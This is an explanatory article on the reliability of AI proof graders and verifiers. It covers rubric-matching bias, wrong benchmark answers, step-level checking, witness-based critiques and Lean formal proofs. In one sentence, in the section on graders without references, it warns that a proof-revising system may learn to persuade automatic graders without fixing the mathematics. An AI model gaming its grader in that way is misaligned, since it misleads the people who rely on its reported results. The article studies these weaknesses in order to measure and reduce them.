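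Without a reference solution, a grader has to work out a correct argument itself to tell whether a missing step is essential or routine. It also has to guess how many points each part is worth. In the first USAMO problem, for example, three of the seven points are for rewriting a digit in a form that is easy to bound. A model could find the flaw in that step and still deduct the wrong number of points, so some of the drop to 0.53 may come from misjudging point values rather than missing errors.

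### When the marking scheme made grading worse

The table gives averages over repeated single gradings. Bias is the model's mark minus the expert mark, so a positive number means over-grading.

| Model | Kappa, with material | Kappa, without | Bias, with material | Bias, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (thinking) | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.61 | 0.46 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
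| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +2.9 | +1.0 |

The last four models agreed with the experts less when given more information. Ospanov and colleagues examined three of them, GPT-5 mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-8B, which they describe as smaller models. They found that these models compared the candidate's wording with each line of the marking scheme and gave credit for the right keywords, even when the argument was wrong.

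One candidate proof for the sixth problem shows how this happens. The task is to divide a circle of cupcakes so that each person values their share at 1 or more. The proof linked a person to a cupcake only if the person valued that single cupcake at 1 or more, which fails when people need several cupcakes to reach 1. It then applied Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching people to items, to these links. The experts gave it 0. Without the marking scheme, GPT-5 mini labelled the first step a fatal flaw and gave the proof 0.75 points on average. With the scheme, it still identified the flaw but awarded partial credit for the later steps that depended on it, averaging 5.62 points. Kimi-K2.5 gave another faulty solution to this problem 0.69 points without the scheme and the full 7 in every attempt with it.

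Ospanov and colleagues think larger models avoid this because they take an early error into account when grading later lines of the marking scheme, but their own cases only partly support that explanation. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at its release, made the same mistake on a solution to the cupcake problem. It penalised the bad definition but gave full credit for the two parts that relied on it.

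Every model tested both ways, except Gemini 3 Pro, gave higher marks with the reference material. GPT-5's bias went from 0.6 points too low to 1.0 point too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict even with the material, so a single correction for leniency would not suit all graders.

### Arguing for every mark

Repeated grading did little to remove these biases. Sixteen gradings by Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 38 of the 48 candidates, so a majority vote mostly repeated the same mistakes. The low temperature in these tests probably also made the gradings more alike.

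The grader that Ospanov and colleagues propose, MABGrader, forces the model to consider other marks. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes the best case it can for each mark from 0 to 7.
2. In a separate role as judge, it rates how fair one of these cases is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that is then converted to a scale from 0 to 1.
3. After rating every case once, it keeps choosing which case to rate again, until it has made 16 ratings in total.

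In round t, the program picks the mark g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of ratings g has had so far and c is set to 0.25. The second term is larger for marks with few ratings. In round 11, for instance, a mark with an average of 0.7 from three ratings scores 1.02, and a mark with 0.5 from one rating scores 1.05. The program therefore rates the second mark again, because its single rating says less about how good the case is.

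This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 for a majority vote to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. Kimi-K2.5 rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 0.64 to 0.66. Most of the gain seems to come from writing a case for every mark. Qwen3.5-27B still reached 0.56 when it rated each case five times, for 40 ratings in all, so choosing adaptively mainly saved computation.

Part of the gain may also come from a preference for low marks. In one example, the judge gave full ratings to the arguments for both 5 and 7, and the program chose 5, the expert mark, because it was lower, although Ospanov and colleagues elsewhere describe ties as broken at random. Choosing the lower mark would help models that over-grade, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already too strict, gained least. Qwen3.5-27B went from over-grading by 1.8 points to under-grading by 1.0.

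The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, since both the cases and the ratings refer to them, so it can't be used for new theorems, where a reliable grader would be most useful.

### Proofs with natural errors

Six problems is a small sample, and the 48 candidates are not independent because many share a problem and a reference. The errors are also edits to correct proofs, which may differ from the mistakes solvers make. A mark doesn't show where the flaw is, so it can't expose an invented flaw as the step labels in Hard2Verify can.

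*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) presents ProofBench, a larger set of natural proofs. It has 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, and where more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues also tested the reference solution and the marking scheme separately. The table gives the average error in points.

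| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution, and adding the reference to the scheme improved only o3's grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, so this comparison doesn't show that references are of little use. The experts also marked with the same schemes, so having a scheme gave the grader the experts' division of points. Some of the improvement therefore comes from closer agreement on what each part is worth rather than better detection of errors.

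The final grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of material and combines several gradings. Its average error is 0.93 points. When it chose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for human experts and 2.48 for a simple grader that only marks proofs right or wrong. A grader can evidently be unreliable on single proofs and still be useful for choosing among them.

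On the natural proofs in ProofBench, Ospanov and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B reached a kappa of 0.80 with the extra material and 0.49 without it. The ceiling of 0.70 is therefore specific to their own harder set, and the extra material can help much more than it did on that set.

On ProofBench, the extra material instead made grading less lenient. GPT-5 over-graded by 1.0 points without it and by 0.3 with it. One likely reason for the difference is that an edited solution follows the reference closely, so it matches the marking scheme even where it is wrong. A natural wrong proof more often takes a different route, so the grader can use the scheme to justify withholding credit.

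Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how well models grade natural proofs without a reference solution. Their IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 proofs by Google's models, and the grader labels each as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four groups are about equal in size, so guessing would get 25% right. The best model, o3, got 54.0%.

The same researchers built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro that is given a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with human averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. Luong and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the 54%. This grader has more material, and averaging its marks over 30 problems reduces random error. If its marks are typically off by two points in random directions, its average over 30 proofs is off by only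 about 0.4. A constant bias remains after averaging but doesn't lower the correlation, as the lenient grader in the kappa example shows.

A grader can therefore rank models well and still give many wrong marks. This one sometimes missed high-level errors of logic. It also sometimes marked down correct solutions that took an unusual route, a mistake that a reference solution can make more likely. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) raises a further problem with systems that revise their proofs repeatedly. If the automatic grader scores the final proofs higher than human experts do, the system may have learned to persuade graders without fixing the mathematics.

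### When the reference is wrong

All these tests treat the reference as correct. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check this assumption for six physics benchmarks whose problems have definite final answers.

The experts reviewed 56 problems from CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and found benchmark errors in 21. One challenge is to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it doesn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The experts repaired 19 of the 21 and dropped the other two.

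CritPt's official answers are not public, so the experts derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on all 70 challenges was 32.3%. Against the experts' answers, it scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges with their original wording, and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after the repairs. Most of the rise therefore came from differences in the reference answers, the grading or the choice of challenges, rather than the repairs. Only one expert reviewed each challenge, so some of the new answers may be wrong too.

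The other benchmarks contain clear examples of wrong reference answers. A question from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between a pair of stars. The official answer is −√2, but neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 98 of the 202 text questions in that set, according to the original grading. The reviewers blamed the benchmark for 86 of these failures, the grader for four and the model for eight. Across four of the benchmarks, reviewers initially disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that two of them checked, so the exact counts are uncertain. The reviewers looked only at rejected answers, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the original graders accepted.

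Errors like these distort the measured accuracy of a critic. Suppose one reference in ten is wrong, and a solver gets 90 of 100 problems right. Nine of its right answers are then labeled "wrong", along with its 10 real errors (assuming none of those matches a wrong reference). A perfect critic flags only the 10 real errors, so it appears to miss nearly half of the 19 "wrong" answers, and its balanced F1 is 0.69. A critic that is given the faulty references and copies them scores 1.00.

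If the solver got 50 problems right, the same share of bad references would lower the perfect critic's score only to 0.95. The distortion grows as solvers improve, because wrong labels then make up more of the apparent errors.

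## Making each step checkable: small claims, witnesses and formal proof

When a critic has no reference solution, or has one that may be wrong, its verdict on a proof is easier to trust if another person or a program can check the basis for it. Four methods aim at this, ranging from writing out each step in full to translating the whole proof into a language that a program can check. A short faulty proof shows how they differ.

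**Claim.** If n is a whole number and 24 divides n², then 12 divides n.

1. 12 divides 24, and 24 divides n², so 12 divides n².
2. It is a standard fact that any number that divides n² also divides n.
3. So 12 divides n.

The claim is true, but step 2 is false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The step looks familiar because it holds for prime numbers, but 12 is not prime. A correct proof starts from 24 = 2³ × 3. A square contains each prime factor an even number of times, so n² contains at least four 2s and two 3s. Then n contains at least two 2s and one 3, so 12 divides n.

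### Expanding each step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the critic expand every step instead of looking for errors directly:

1. The critic splits the proof into single deductions and marks each one as open.
2. For each deduction, it writes a longer version that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. Any non-trivial result from outside the proof needs its own proof or a precise source, and a note on why it applies.
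3. If everything has support, the critic marks the step as verified. It marks the step as flawed only if it can name an exact false statement, an invalid inference or a misapplied theorem. Otherwise the step stays open.
4. The critic then re-examines any flawed step. If the objection turns out to be a quibble about wording or convention, it reopens the step.

The critic accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects a proof after confirming a flaw, or after five more attempts in a row without progress.

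In the example, the critic would have to write out the "standard fact" exactly as step 2 uses it and find a source for it. The fact appears in the sources only for primes and similar special cases, and the general version fails for 4 and 2. The instructions also forbid the critic from repairing the proof with the correct argument.

Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of ten questions that came up in mathematicians' own research. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. All four methods in the table used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, and the figures are averages over three trials. A rejection counted only if the verifier also named a faulty step.

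| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total right (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, ordinary prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| One sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Expanding each step | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

The whole-proof checks found about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, and Sun's method, which expands the steps, found all 10. But reading one sentence at a time gave as many correct verdicts overall as Sun's method, so most of the improvement may come from going slowly. Sun's method caught one more invalid proof than sentence-by-sentence reading but also rejected one more valid proof, and these differences are far too small to rank the two methods.

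All three simpler methods repeatedly accepted one flawed proof by Aletheia, a research agent from Google. Sun analyses a flawed Aletheia proof whose error resembles step 2 of the example. The proof states as a general rule that a certain number attached to a shape doubles when another shape covers it twice. The rule fails for the infinite shapes in the proof, but the rest of the argument follows correctly from it.

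The three false alarms all involved unstated conventions. In two, the proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but the experts assumed they were positive. In the third, the proof relied on a property that specialists in the field assume by default that certain groups have. Sun's method accepted this proof when it also received the reference solution and the problem's original conditions.

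Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt only asked it to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. Sun suspects, perhaps rightly, that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training. If it hadn't, a one-sentence prompt worked better than the whole procedure.

### Rewriting the proof as small claims

Pseudo-formalization, the method of Barkallah and colleagues, rewrites the proof before checking it. A model turns the proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. The example would become:

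- **Lemma 1.** If 24 divides n², then 12 divides n².
- **Lemma 2.** If m divides n², then m divides n.
- **Theorem.** If 24 divides n², then 12 divides n. The proof applies Lemma 1, then Lemma 2 with m = 12.

The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the other modules it uses are correct. The theorem passes because it follows from the two lemmas. Lemma 2 fails, and the truth of the theorem does not affect that result. Finally, another call to the model, the *calibrator*, compares the reported errors with the original proof and drops those that are trivial or that the rewriting introduced.

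The rewriting has to preserve mistakes, but a model might replace a flawed argument with a correct one and hide the error. The instructions therefore forbid repairs, and another model call compares each module with the original text and sends back any that differ.

On Hard2Verify, pseudo-formalization found about as many wrong steps as an ordinary check, but after eight runs it flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof as wrong.

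Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the calibrator's judgement, it did worse than an ordinary check. With the rewritten proof but no separate checking of modules, it still did better than an ordinary check, so part of the benefit comes from the clearer text. Checking each original step in a separate call, with the full solution in view, took about 56 calls per solution and found only as many errors as one ordinary call. By contrast, checking single sentences worked well in Sun's test, though the models and proofs were different.

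Errors in research papers were much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than an ordinary check, but both missed roughly 40% even after eight runs. On 16 First Proof solutions, where a critique had to give the right reason, one run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of the 24 errors and an ordinary check found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Their objections were right about equally often (77% and 76%).

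*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a related system, translates a solution into steps of fixed types. A program redoes the calculations and checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, while a model judges the deductions. In the example, the program could confirm that 24 is 2 × 12, but step 2 is a deduction, so a model would have to catch the error.

On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. Good solvers now get nearly all such problems right. If 950 of 1,000 solutions were correct and the rates stayed the same, VeryTrace would reject about 108 correct solutions and 45 faulty ones, so about 70% of its rejections would be false alarms.

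VeryTrace also gives solvers feedback, for up to five rounds. With this feedback, a Qwen3 reasoning model correctly answered 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, up from 25. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with a model's judgement, the score was 25 again. The program's checks seem to matter, although a difference of two problems is weak evidence.

### Critiques that carry a witness

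A system can avoid checking every step by requiring the critic to prove its objection. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this proof a *witness*. It might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines, and a reader must be able to check it from a short excerpt of the answer.

In their definition, a critique of an answer a to a question q consists of a claim and a witness w. A verifier V with a limited budget B of time or effort then runs

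Check_V(w; q, a, B),

which returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". The critique is *valid* if the result is "upheld". The verifier must be *sound*, which means that it never upholds a false witness, but it doesn't need to follow the whole answer or be able to solve the problem.

A valid critique of the example would be "Step 2 is false, because 12 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6." Anyone who can divide can check this. The witness, 6, refutes the step but not the claim, because 24 does not divide 36.

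A critique that blamed step 1 would fail, even though the proof is faulty. Marro and colleagues' rules reject a critique if the answer has errors but not the one alleged, so a critique that invents a flaw gets no credit for correctly judging the answer wrong. But the rules uphold a critique that names several flaws if at least one is real, even if another is invented.

Some flaws have no short witness. Suppose step 2 read only "Clearly, 12 divides n." That statement is true, so it has no counterexample, but it assumes what the proof should show. Marro and colleagues allow an "obscurity" claim for such cases, in which the witness identifies the missing reason. The verifier still has to judge whether the gap is serious, so this kind of critique again depends on opinion. A false claim that some object exists is also hard to refute, since no single example can show that there is none, and matters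 of taste have no witness at all.

In their experiment, eight models wrote questions in 44 fields of mathematics, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. The models not involved in a dispute judged it, and when these judges disagreed, people decided. Critics objected to 618 answers. The model judges upheld 566 of the objections, rejected 10 and left people to decide almost all the others.

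An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those 160 was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% in pairs of the strongest models. The low rate for strong models is encouraging, but this test can't detect cases where both models made the same error.

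GPT-3.5 was by far the weakest solver, but when it judged the disputes, its judgments ranked the models in nearly the same order as human judgments did. This supports the idea that checking a specific objection is much easier than solving the problem. But the solver could concede during the debate that the judges read, so a weak judge may sometimes have only had to notice the concession.

A witness can also be long if a program can check it. In August 2026, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein described how three researchers answered a cryptography preprint with a computer-checked proof. According to Bernstein (2026), the proof shows that the amount of computation the preprint's algorithm needs, relative to its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), so it grows exponentially.

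### Formal proof

A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it. If the kernel accepts a proof, whether a person or a model wrote it, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms that the proof uses.

In Lean, the claim in the example could read

`example (n : ℕ) (h : 24 ∣ n ^ 2) : 12 ∣ n`

where ℕ is the set of whole numbers and ∣ means "divides". A line-by-line translation of the faulty proof would get stuck at step 2. Lean's library has the fact for primes, but using it here would require a proof that 12 is prime. Getting stuck doesn't by itself show that a step is wrong, since the translator may have overlooked a result that would justify it.

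A successful formal proof doesn't show that the original prose was sound. Lean would accept a proof that goes through the 12 possible remainders when n is divided by 12 and finds that 24 divides n² only if the remainder is 0. This proves the claim, but it doesn't use the three steps in the example. A model that formalizes a faulty proof can repair it in this way, and the text that people read will still contain the error.

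The formal statement can also differ from the intended one. If the translator left out the square and wrote `24 ∣ n`, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would still accept a proof of it, so someone has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on.

Added axioms are another risk. If a user declared step 2 to be an axiom, Lean would accept the original three steps. Because the axiom is false, Lean would also accept a proof of anything else, including that 4 divides 2. There are claimed Lean proofs of both answers to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mintpath advertises its public Lean package *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, with two added axioms. Arthanari (2026) claims the opposite in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. At least one of the two must rely on a false assumption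 or prove something other than what it claims.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how researchers now use formal proof. The hypothesis is about deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI found a faster algorithm, and the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

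In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with its paper. The Lean theorem correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker time bound than the paper gives. The Lean proof does not verify the paper's stronger bound, but the weaker one is still less than exponential, which is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). For comparison, 2^(n/log n) is weaker than 2^(√n), but both eventually fall below 2^(cn) for every c above zero.

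Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the stronger bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. The theorem describes how running time grows for ever larger inputs, so it doesn't help anyone write a faster program.

Anthropic published its own refutation on the same day. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper, which says that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other copies of those models reviewed it. Models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. This does not weaken Lean's check of the theorem, but the printed argument was reviewed only by copies of the models, which may share the same blind spots.

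The kernel checks a formal proof however long it is, so people need to read only the statement, the definitions and any added axioms. Those can be long and technical, but they are usually much shorter than the proof. Marro and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that AI-written formal proofs only shift the problem by making people trust proofs that are too long to read.

The main obstacle to formal proof used to be the work of writing it. A September post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The post suggests that this factor is probably very large in complexity theory, which would explain why researchers had formalized so little of it. AI is quickly reducing the work required. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*,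 GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and check OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow.

### Research proofs and everyday arguments

To see which mistakes these methods need to catch in research, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, read the First Proof mathematicians' reports on failed AI proofs. They found four kinds of failure:

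- **Invented citation:** the proof relies on a paper or lemma that doesn't exist.
- **Smuggled premise:** it asserts a claim it needs without a proof or source.
- **Changed problem:** it solves an easier problem without saying so.
- **Missing connection:** each part works separately, but nothing shows that the parts fit together.

They then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the reports. All eight had a smuggled premise, but none had a clearly invented citation. One proof relied on a false statement, described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", even though the question depended on whether that statement was true. Step 2 of the divisibility proof makes the same error.

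Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a detector that looks for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and then asks a model whether the claim is both needed and unsupported. All five of its confirmed flags were right, but they covered only four of the eight proofs. The other four had no such phrase and mostly applied real results where their conditions didn't hold. One person judged these eight proofs, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is in stronger models.

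Expanding each step works well for catching smuggled premises, because the critic has to write down the missing result and its conditions. Pseudo-formalization can also expose them, and Lean rejects any step that lacks a proof or an axiom. A changed problem is harder to catch, because every step may be sound even though the proof is of the wrong theorem. In Lean, the same mistake appears as a formal statement that doesn't match the question. Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate check to their First Proof test for whether the theorem in the proof matches the one in the problem.

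Expanding steps and pseudo-formalization can be used on any research proof, but they missed many errors when tested on published papers. Lean gives much stronger assurance, but only where its libraries, or a model's additions to them, cover the subject.

Formal proof is not yet routine in economic theory. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results and OpenAI's Codex try to refute them, with numerical simulations as a further check. The pair caught three of its own false claims. A single careful pass by Claude produced the most polished text, but without a second critic or a numerical check. The comparison covered only one problem, and Koren did not verify the mathematics, so it illustrates the method but does not measure how well it works.

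Everyday arguments nearly always leave premises out. For example, someone might say, "Dana isn't at the office, because her car is at home." A critic can object that Dana may have taken the train, which is a valid counterexample to the inference. But the argument is reasonable if everyone involved knows that Dana always drives. A strict checker would reject most everyday arguments for such gaps, as Sun's method rejected proofs that relied on a convention. A checker that fills in missing premises, however, can accept a bad argument.

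VeryTrace tries to limit this by having a model list the problem's implicit assumptions before it sees the solution. However, the next step also allows assumptions that the solution introduces, and a model judges whether they are acceptable.

Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on everyday logic with CLUTRR, a set of short stories from which a model must work out how two people are related. The program could check only 2.8% of the calculation steps on CLUTRR, compared with 80.7% on AIME, so a model made nearly all the judgements. VeryTrace still raised accuracy from 36.7% to 61.7% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 36.0% to 70.0% for the Qwen3 reasoning model. But CoVe, which only has the model answer its own checking questions, reached 70.3% with Qwen3.
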